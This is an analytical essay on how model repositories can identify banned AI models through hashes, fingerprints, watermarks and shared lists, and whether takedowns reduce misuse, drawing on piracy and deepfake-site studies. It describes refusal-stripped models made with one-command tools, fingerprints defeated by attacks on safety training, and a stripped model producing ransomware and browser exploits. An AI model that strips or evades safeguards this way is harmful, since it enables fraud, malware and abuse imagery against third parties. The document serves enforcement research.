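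Other methods need only a model's answers. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, search for prompts that strongly bias the original model towards particular words, then check whether the suspect model has the same biases. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* describes a test that compares two models' next-word predictions. The test uses unrelated models as controls to show how much agreement to expect by chance.

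*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by the patterns that appear when it refuses a request. These patterns survived compression, fine-tuning, adapters and merging, but were vulnerable to attacks that break a model's safety training. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding copies with that training removed.

Researchers can look for small regularities in the pictures an image model generates. In *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, Ha, Ding and colleagues used a model's pictures to identify its likely parent, including for models from popular platforms. This could help when an investigator can use a hosted service but can't get the model's files.

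*Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that a base model's traces survive light modification better than heavy training. Using sets of 16 pictures, its method matched lightly modified and merged models to the right base model in 551 of 576 attempts (96%), but succeeded in only 1 of 360 attempts with models heavily trained in a distinct style, such as anime. In a separate test with adapters, the base model accounted for 61% of the variation in the features the method measures, and the adapter's style for 24%. From such a fingerprint, a moderator can learn more about the base model than about what the adapter adds, such as a particular person's face.

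That is a serious limitation for repositories, because adapters made up 22,806 of the 23,947 image models that Wang and colleagues identified as tailored for prohibited uses. A repository could compare the weights in two adapter files directly. But Bin Adil and Aamir and Tang and colleagues tested complete language models, so their error rates may not apply to adapters.

### Watermarks and declared ancestry

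A developer can put an identifying signal, or watermark, into a model before publishing it, for example by training the model to give a particular answer to a secret prompt. Thorn and All Tech Is Human's *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, a submission to the US standards agency NIST, suggests adjusting the part of an image model that produces the final picture so that every picture carries an invisible mark.

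Some watermarking methods require expensive retraining and may make the model worse, according to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026). Later fine-tuning can also alter the watermark, as *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) notes. A developer cannot add a watermark to copies people have already downloaded, and somebody who makes an adapter for abuse has no reason to watermark it.

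A simpler approach is to ask uploaders which model they started from. Hugging Face has a field for this, but it is optional and nobody verifies the answers. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier survey that found more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent. But uploaders named a base model for 92.43% of the image models that Wang and colleagues studied across eight sites. This may be because an adapter is useless to people who don't know which model it fits.

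Declarations can be wrong even if nobody means to deceive. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) examined four public adapters for the language model Llama 3.1. One had no effect, and another had apparently come from the earlier Llama 3. A declaration still helps a repository decide which models to compare first. But even if an uploader truthfully names a popular base model, the repository can't tell from that whether the file is a copy of a banned adapter.

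### What it would cost to check every model

Checking files against a hash list takes little computation however many models a site has, because the repository looks up each file once. To find similar models, it has to compare fingerprints in pairs. Checking 3 million models against 1,000 banned ones takes 3 billion comparisons, and comparing every model with every other takes about 4.5 trillion (3,000,000 × 2,999,999 ÷ 2). At a thousandth of a second per comparison, one processor would need 35 days for the first task and about 143 years for the second.

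A repository can avoid many of these comparisons by first sorting models by architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of their layers. This works because the weights of two models can't be lined up if their architectures differ. If the 3 million models and the 1,000 banned ones were both spread evenly across 50 architectures, the repository would need to check each model against only 20 banned ones. One processor could make those 60 million comparisons in under 17 hours.

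Real models are much less evenly spread. If one architecture accounted for half of all models and half of the banned ones, that group alone would need 750 million comparisons (1.5 million × 500). Of the image models that named a base in Wang and colleagues' study, 57% belonged to the Illustrious or Pony families, which both descend from SDXL. Filtering therefore saves less work with these models. It can also miss a relative, as when modelDNA found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had built it by adding layers to an existing design.

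Making the fingerprints would take longer than comparing them. At two minutes each, fingerprinting 3 million models would take 100,000 machine-hours, or about four days on 1,000 machines. The fingerprints would take up about 4.5 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. Once the existing models were fingerprinted, the repository would mainly have to process new uploads. Hugging Face grew by an average of roughly 2,400 models a day between August 2023 and September 2026, which would require four machines. It could require more, because the site's growth may have accelerated and the two-minute figure is for models with 7 billion parameters.

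A large company can afford this much computing, but the method also needs an extremely low rate of false matches. If one comparison in a million produced a false match, 3 billion comparisons would produce 3,000. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take staff 1,000 hours. If the rate were one in a thousand, staff would have 3 million to review. None of these studies made enough comparisons to show that its method is accurate enough for automatic removal.

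### Why a match does not settle whether to remove a model

A harmless derivative also resembles its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir note that models fine-tuned from the same base typically have similarities of at least 0.99. A banned version of Mistral-7B could therefore look almost identical to a medical assistant and a translation tool built from the same model.

To distinguish a modified copy of a model from one that only shares its base, a program can subtract the base model's weights and compare the changes. Changes from different training runs usually have little in common, so two models with similar changes probably share more than a base. This is harder when the changes are small. One fine-tuned version of Llama 2 had a similarity of 0.9998 to its parent, and heavy compression can alter the weights about as much as light training does. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) found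 that subtle differences could confuse a method for reconstructing models' family trees.

Bin Adil and Aamir estimated the shares of the three models merged to make Monarch-7B at 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. Its maker had published the shares as 36%, 34% and 30%. If one of them had been a banned model, the repository would still have to decide how large a share to allow, and whether the merged model had kept the banned ability.

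Thorn and All Tech Is Human classify models by what they can do instead of where they came from. They distinguish between models that cannot produce child abuse images, those that can when asked, those that do so by accident, and those optimised to do so. They recommend that repositories refuse to host the optimised models and keep out other models that can produce such images until somebody fixes them. If that is impractical, a repository could run these other models on its own servers, where it can filter requests, without offering the files for download.

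A repository's response should probably depend on how closely a file matches a banned model. If the file is identical to one that staff have already banned, the repository can block it automatically. A slightly compressed copy will probably have the same abilities, but a person should confirm the match. A model with substantial further training needs a new assessment, because somebody might have taken a model whose safeguards had been removed and retrained it to refuse harmful requests, and it would still resemble the banned version.

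Wrongly identifying a model as a copy can also harm its developer's reputation. In July 2025, an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. On one measure, the two models' weights had a correlation of 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim, and the analysis disappeared from the group's repository before any neutral party repeated it. modelDNA therefore reports that weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model, and lets other people rerun the comparison.

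### Pages without descriptions

Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports, which work only if users can tell that something is wrong. Wang and colleagues found that 62.00% of the 942 Hugging Face project pages holding files for the Civitai archive had no model card, and another 18.47% had an empty one. On these pages, 80.47% of the total, visitors had little except file names to judge by.

A user who sees an unexplained file called "Test model" has no reason to report it, and software that looks for suspicious words in descriptions has no text to scan. A moderator would have to run the model or recognise its hash to identify it. The archive's index could help, since it connects the files to their original names and sample pictures.

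The pages also make it harder to remove files selectively, because about a third of them held more than 100 model files each. On one page with 9,982 files, Wang and colleagues identified 365 as belonging to models advertised for prohibited uses. Hashes would let Hugging Face delete those 365 without removing thousands of files that nobody had assessed. Requiring a description with every upload would also help, although uploaders could write a misleading one.

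### Sharing lists between repositories

Technology companies already share hashes of illegal images. Staff at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assess suspected child abuse images and videos. When they classify one as criminal, the IWF adds its hash to a list for companies and the police, as its *Our Dynamic Lists* explains. Each company can then find copies without judging the image again.

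Thorn has a similar dataset for models that can produce child abuse images. Companies can request access, but Thorn warns that the list covers only some of these models. Repositories could also share hashes of other banned models, as Wang and colleagues recommend. Recipients cannot reconstruct a model from its hash, so a company can share the list without sending anyone the files. The list should still be kept private, because visitors to the Civitai archive can enter a hash and get a link to the model.

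Other kinds of model are harder to put on a common list. Child abuse images are illegal in most countries, but repositories disagree about celebrity models and sexual content. A useful list would give the reason for each entry, so that a repository could apply only the entries that match its own rules. It would also need an appeals process, since one wrong entry could remove a lawful model from every participating site.

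Repositories could add fingerprints to the list to catch modified copies, but they would all have to use the same method. modelDNA's fingerprints can be compared only because the tool samples the same positions each time. TrFP is more reliable if its test inputs stay secret, but keeping them secret becomes harder as more companies use them.

A shared list works only on sites that check it. The Civitai archive publishes no content policy or takedown procedure, and a peer-to-peer network may have no operator who could block an upload. Having Hugging Face check the list would be especially useful because it stores thousands of the archive's files.

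## Whether partial enforcement still reduces misuse

A website that ignores every shared list of banned models can keep a banned model online for years. The ban may still prevent some abuse if few people find that website or know how to use the file. A takedown can change a model's availability, its ease of use, the number of people who use it or the amount of harm it causes without changing the other three.

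Suppose 10,000 people a month download an adapter for making fake nudes. Hugging Face removes it, and 2,000 people a month then find a copy somewhere else. Determined people can still get the adapter, but 80% fewer people get it each month. Harm would probably fall by less than 80%, because the people who keep looking are likely to be the heaviest users. If those 2,000 people would have made half of all the pictures, the number of pictures would fall by only 50%.

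Counts of surviving copies measure only availability. Evidence about effort and users is scarcer, and the best of it comes from film piracy.

### Easier installation and new applications

10a Labs searched GitHub for applications built on stripped language models and found 1,643. Programmers were publishing about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025.

The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, before the surge in new stripped models, so a growing supply of those models doesn't explain the timing. That surge came in November, when people started using Heretic, a program that removes a model's refusals with a single command. 10a Labs links the earlier rise in applications to Ollama, a program that downloads a language model from its own repository and runs it on an ordinary computer, also with one command. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the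 applications, while only 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the applications use Dolphin, a family of stripped models in Ollama's repository.

If convenience drives use, removing the convenient version of a model could reduce misuse even when the weights survive elsewhere. But the evidence that it does is only a correlation. AI coding assistants also improved during 2025, making every kind of application easier to write, and open models became more capable. 10a Labs did not count applications built on ordinary open models. If those also increased about fivefold, the growth would have little to do with stripped models. 10a Labs also gives no monthly figures for Ollama's use, so the link depends on a rough match in dates. As with the counts of copies, nobody checked GPT-5's classifications.

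The figures count programs, not users. Most of the programs may have hardly any users, but 110 of them mention the messaging service Telegram, where a bot can serve many people who have never installed a model.

In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, after filtering sexual pictures out of its training data. Anyone could have retrained the model to produce sexual images, but few people did. Kamachee and colleagues found 186 models tagged as sexual on Civitai that were based on version 2, compared with 37,075 based on version 1 and 19,015 based on SDXL, a later model for which the company seems to have dropped the filter.

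This comparison exaggerates the filter's effect. The ratios that Kamachee and colleagues report imply that version 2 also had about 80 times fewer non-sexual models than version 1, so it was unpopular for almost everything. Relative to non-sexual models, sexual models were about 2.5 times rarer for version 2 than for version 1. Users complained about the filter, so it may have caused some of version 2's general unpopularity, but they also disliked how version 2 handled celebrities and artists' styles. People who avoided version 2 could use version 1 instead, so the comparison doesn't show that the filter reduced the total amount of abuse.

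### What happened when Britain blocked piracy sites

British courts ordered internet providers to block piracy sites in several waves, which let economists compare blocking one site with blocking many. The films stayed online, and people could get around the blocks by using a VPN or finding another site. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) used records from a company that tracks volunteers' web browsing.

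For the largest wave of site blocks, in November 2014, Danaher and colleagues had data on 24,620 people over seven months. The blocks applied to almost everyone, so with no unaffected group for comparison, they compared people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never visited them. If the heavy users' habits changed more after the blocks, and had not already been changing faster before them, the blocks were probably the cause. For the two earlier waves, they had only averages for ten groups of users.

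| Wave | Newly blocked sites | Other piracy sites | VPN sites | Paid legal streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | Visits to similar sites rose | Visits rose | No lasting change |
| November 2013 | 19 | Visits fell at some types of site | Visits rose | Up 8% |
| November 2014 | 53 | Visits fell | No clear change | Up 7% to 12% |

*Changes among people who had used the blocked sites.*

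When only The Pirate Bay was blocked, its users went to other piracy sites. Blocking many sites at once made some users give up piracy and pay for content. Danaher and colleagues think this happened because it takes time to find a new site and learn to use it, and because a person who has lost 19 familiar sites is less likely to know another. In 2013, visits fell at sites that store whole films but not at torrent sites, where users share files with each other. This is evidence against another explanation they considered, that the larger waves of blocking frightened people by signalling a crackdown, because fear should have reduced visits to both kinds of site.

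The increase of 7% to 12% was modest, amounting to two or three extra visits a year to a legal service for each affected person. Smith's *Website Blocking Revisited* reported a larger effect on piracy itself, a 22% fall among users affected by the 2014 blocks. Smith also co-wrote the 2020 paper, which no longer estimated the fall in visits to unblocked sites because those visits had already been declining slightly.

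Danaher and colleagues followed users for only three months after each wave, so some may have returned to piracy later. Legal alternatives were also improving. Netflix had reached Britain only four months before the Pirate Bay block, which may partly explain why the later waves pushed more people towards paying. The research centre behind the study receives money from the American film industry's trade association, although the economists say it had no control over their work.

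Takedowns are less effective against model files than against pirated films because a downloaded model can be used indefinitely, whereas people who watch pirated films keep looking for new ones, so a block affects existing viewers too. If 1,000 people a month download a model, 24,000 will have it after two years. A takedown that prevents 80% of later downloads reduces this to 14,400 (40% fewer) if it happens after one year, or to 5,600 (77% fewer) if it happens after one month. Speed therefore matters much more for models than for films, although people do return to repositories for newer and better versions.

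Film pirates also have a good legal substitute, while people who want fake nudes of a classmate have none. If they can't find the adapter, they must give up or look for another way to make the images, such as a nudification app. The lack of a legal substitute could make them search harder. On the other hand, running an image model takes more skill than watching a film, and Kamachee and colleagues point out that many people who make deepfakes of others are teenagers with little technical ability.

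Piracy research suggests that enforcement works better against sites that store files than against sites that link to them. According to Danaher and colleagues' review, closing Megaupload, which stored films, raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5% to 8.5%. Closing Kino.to, a German site that mostly linked to films stored elsewhere, did not increase legal viewing, and new link sites replaced it. The archive of deleted Civitai models resembles Kino.to because it mainly links to files on other sites. Hugging Face, which stores thousands of those files, is closer to Megaupload. Deleting the files would probably reduce misuse more than closing the archive, provided that volunteers didn't quickly upload them again.

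### The closure of MrDeepFakes

The closest test involving deepfakes is the closure of MrDeepFakes, a large site where people shared and requested fake pornography. According to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), visitors on 5 May 2025 found a notice that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently and that the site had lost data. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier.

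Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied activity on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. The sites were 4chan and two they called Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors there. For each section with deepfakes, they estimated what would have happened without the new law or the closure. They based the estimate on a combination of ordinary pornography sections from the same site that had followed the same trend before the closure.

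| Section | Extra posts a week | Extra new contributors a week |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | 103 | 11 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | 17 (no clear change) | No reliable estimate |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 (no clear change) | No reliable estimate |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Users are anonymous |

*Difference between actual activity and the estimate.*

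Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity to other sites without suppressing it. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request section, 86.1% asked for a sexual fake of a real person. Most seemed to concern private individuals, such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

The study is strong evidence that the closure did not stop the growth of deepfakes elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the closure caused the increase. AI image tools were improving throughout the period, which would have affected the deepfake sections far more than the ordinary pornography used for comparison. Activity on Website A had begun to rise above the comparison trend in mid-March, more than a month before the vote. 4chan's trend is harder to interpret because the site was offline for most of the two weeks before the vote.

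MrDeepFakes was also too small to account for the whole increase. Its users published 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. The site may have been several times busier by the end, but the increase on Website A alone was more than five times that average. Much of the growth probably came from people who had never used MrDeepFakes.

The posts show how often people shared or requested fakes, but not how many victims there were or how badly the pictures affected them. The study also didn't test coordinated enforcement, because Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign that the three remaining sites were removing deepfakes. After the closure, as after the Pirate Bay block, users had plenty of other places to go. Nobody has studied what happens when most of the large deepfake sites close at the same time.

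### What Hugging Face can't do and what it hasn't done

Hugging Face can act quickly when a model threatens the people who download it. Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, published on 27 November 2026, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model pages on the site. Five contained malicious files, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. Two days after publication, all five pages were disabled, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

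A copy of one file that Hugging Face took down, with the same SHA-256 hash, was still on Ollama and had 173 recorded downloads. Hugging Face could not remove that copy, but its takedown stopped new downloads from the original pages. The number of people harmed is unknown but probably lower than the number of downloads, because in the main campaign the malware stayed inside the file until someone ran a command to unpack it.

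Hugging Face has been much less consistent with models that endanger other people. The stripped model it removed in October 2026 was a version of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and its name advertised it for "offensive cyber". But Stokel-Walker found in November that another user's version of the same model was still online. Its page described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers said they had tested it by having it produce working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what a victim types). The site still hosted thousands of other stripped models.

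The phrase "offensive cybersecurity" can also describe lawful work, since businesses hire specialists to attack their own networks and find weak points. That might explain some of the company's caution about stripped models, but it hardly explains why a page promoting ransomware stayed up after the company had removed a similar one.

Hugging Face could have found that page by searching its own site for the word "ransomware", and open weights didn't prevent it from acting on what it found. It could also have published a rule for stripped models, so that uploaders knew what to expect and outsiders could check whether the company followed it. Uploaders might respond by rewriting their descriptions, but a model is harder for would-be criminals to find if its page can't mention crime.

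Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this differs from distributing finished versions on a mass scale. The piracy studies support that distinction. They also suggest that Hugging Face would achieve more by acting against all the close substitutes for a banned model than by removing one and leaving the rest easy to find.

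### Lawful users, worse hosts and false reassurance

A broad ban on stripped models would affect many people who do nothing wrong. 10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or malware, or to exploit the missing safeguards. It classified the rest as ambiguous, including general chatbots, document-processing tools and some of the cybersecurity tools. For example, a lawyer might want a stripped model to summarise violent evidence that an ordinary model refuses to discuss.

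Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, says most of the demand for stripped models comes from lawful research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Woodward agrees that security professionals can use them to investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks. Nobody has measured how people use these models, and Weidmann has a stake in the answer. The figures from 10a Labs don't answer the question either, because an ambiguous application could have mostly harmless or mostly harmful users.

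Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers who discovered how to strip refusals from models, has called for a way to customise them without removing nearly all their safeguards. Hugging Face could encourage this by continuing to host models with only narrow changes, such as one that discusses software flaws but still refuses to write ransomware. Someone would have to test whether each model had kept its other safeguards, and another user could remove them later.

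Enforcement can also push people towards hosts with no rules. Website B seems to respond to takedown requests, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that Website A offers no way to request a removal and apparently ignores the requests it gets. A victim is worse off if the same picture moves from a site like Website B to one like Website A. People who move may also meet others who encourage them to make more. If a ban cut the number of people making fake nudes by 30%, the total number of images would still rise if each remaining person made over 43% more.

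A similar shift occurred in the United States in 2018, when two large sites for sex advertisements closed shortly after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro summarise research by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, who found that advertisements and visits increased on foreign sites within months, but found no effect on arrests for prostitution or on violence against women. Anyone who counted only closures would have called the policy a success, because both American sites did disappear.

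Repositories and governments can overestimate how much removing models reduces misuse. A company that reports 10,000 removals has not shown that fewer people use such models, and a developer might publish a dangerous model because it expects repositories to deal with any problems. The risk of false reassurance doesn't justify leaving an abusive model online, but it is a good reason to measure takedowns by what users do afterwards.

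### Many abusers or one attacker

When a kind of abuse is common, each person who gives up reduces the harm. If 10,000 people would have used an adapter to make fake nudes and a takedown stops 8,000 of them, thousands of victims may be spared even though the other 2,000 continue. Many of those who give up will be the people with the least skill and patience, who may be a large share of the offenders.

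Partial enforcement does less to prevent a catastrophe that needs only one attacker. Suppose five groups could use a model to cause a disaster, and a takedown leaves each with an independent 20% chance of getting it. The chance that at least one group gets it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With 20 groups, it is about 99%. The danger falls by the full 80% only if there is a single group.

The 20% estimate is also far too optimistic for a skilled group. It could download the model on the day of its release, before anyone knew it was dangerous, or find a private copy later. It could also strip the safeguards from the ordinary release itself. If each of the five groups had a 90% chance of getting the model, at least one would almost certainly get it.

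Even a small reduction in risk can be worthwhile when the potential harm is enormous. If an attack could kill a million people, a takedown that lowered its chance from 1% to 0.9% would prevent an expected 1,000 deaths. That would easily justify removing the file, but it would not justify publishing the model in the first place on the assumption that a repository could remove it later.

Cyberattacks can belong to either group. Stokel-Walker reports tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after researchers removed its safeguards. These results don't show that anyone has been harmed. A browser's maker may also have fixed a known flaw, which would protect everyone who has installed the update.

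Taking down the most accessible versions of such a model could prevent many attacks if thousands of inexperienced criminals were using it against people with outdated browsers. It would probably make no difference to a skilled team attacking a power grid, unless it delayed the team long enough for the grid operator to repair its systems. A repository's staff can't tell from a download which kind of user made it.

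### How to find out

Hugging Face could use records it already has to answer part of the question of whether partial enforcement reduces misuse. When it removed the stripped GLM-5.3 model in October, users could switch to several similar models on the same site. It could publish weekly downloads for the removed model and its closest substitutes, before and after the takedown. If the removed model had been getting 100 downloads a week and the substitutes together gained 90, the takedown changed very little. If they gained only 10, most of its potential users either gave up or left the site. Ollama would have to publish similar figures to show whether they gave up or went elsewhere.

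An experiment would give a clearer answer. Danaher and colleagues cite a study by Sivan, Smith and Telang, who randomly moved pirate links lower in some people's search results and found that those people then watched more films legally. Hugging Face could try something similar with stripped models that its rules currently allow, so it wouldn't have to leave up anything it would otherwise delete.

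The repository would first sort the models into families, each containing every stripped version and repackaged copy of one original. It would then randomly choose which families to leave alone, which to hide partly from its listings and which to hide completely. The researchers would compare downloads for whole families, because hiding one file may only send people to another in the same family. If hiding half of a family had no effect but hiding all of it cut downloads sharply, models would resemble the piracy sites in Britain, and removing them one at a time would be mostly wasted effort.

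Download counts don't measure harm. To test whether enforcement reduces fake nudes, Hugging Face could require a login for its image-editing Spaces, introducing the rule one country at a time, in random order, over several months. Researchers could then compare reports to hotlines and schools in countries with and without the rule. The experiment might detect only a large effect, because some people would use VPNs to avoid the rule, other websites offer the same service, and many victims never report the abuse.

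Researchers can't count catastrophes that haven't happened, but they could test how much skill it takes to get around a takedown. They could recruit people ranging from students to professional security testers and give each a week to find a removed model and work out how to run it, stopping before they download anything dangerous. If most of the students failed and almost all the professionals succeeded, a takedown might still be useful against casual abuse, but nobody should rely on it to stop a capable attacker.
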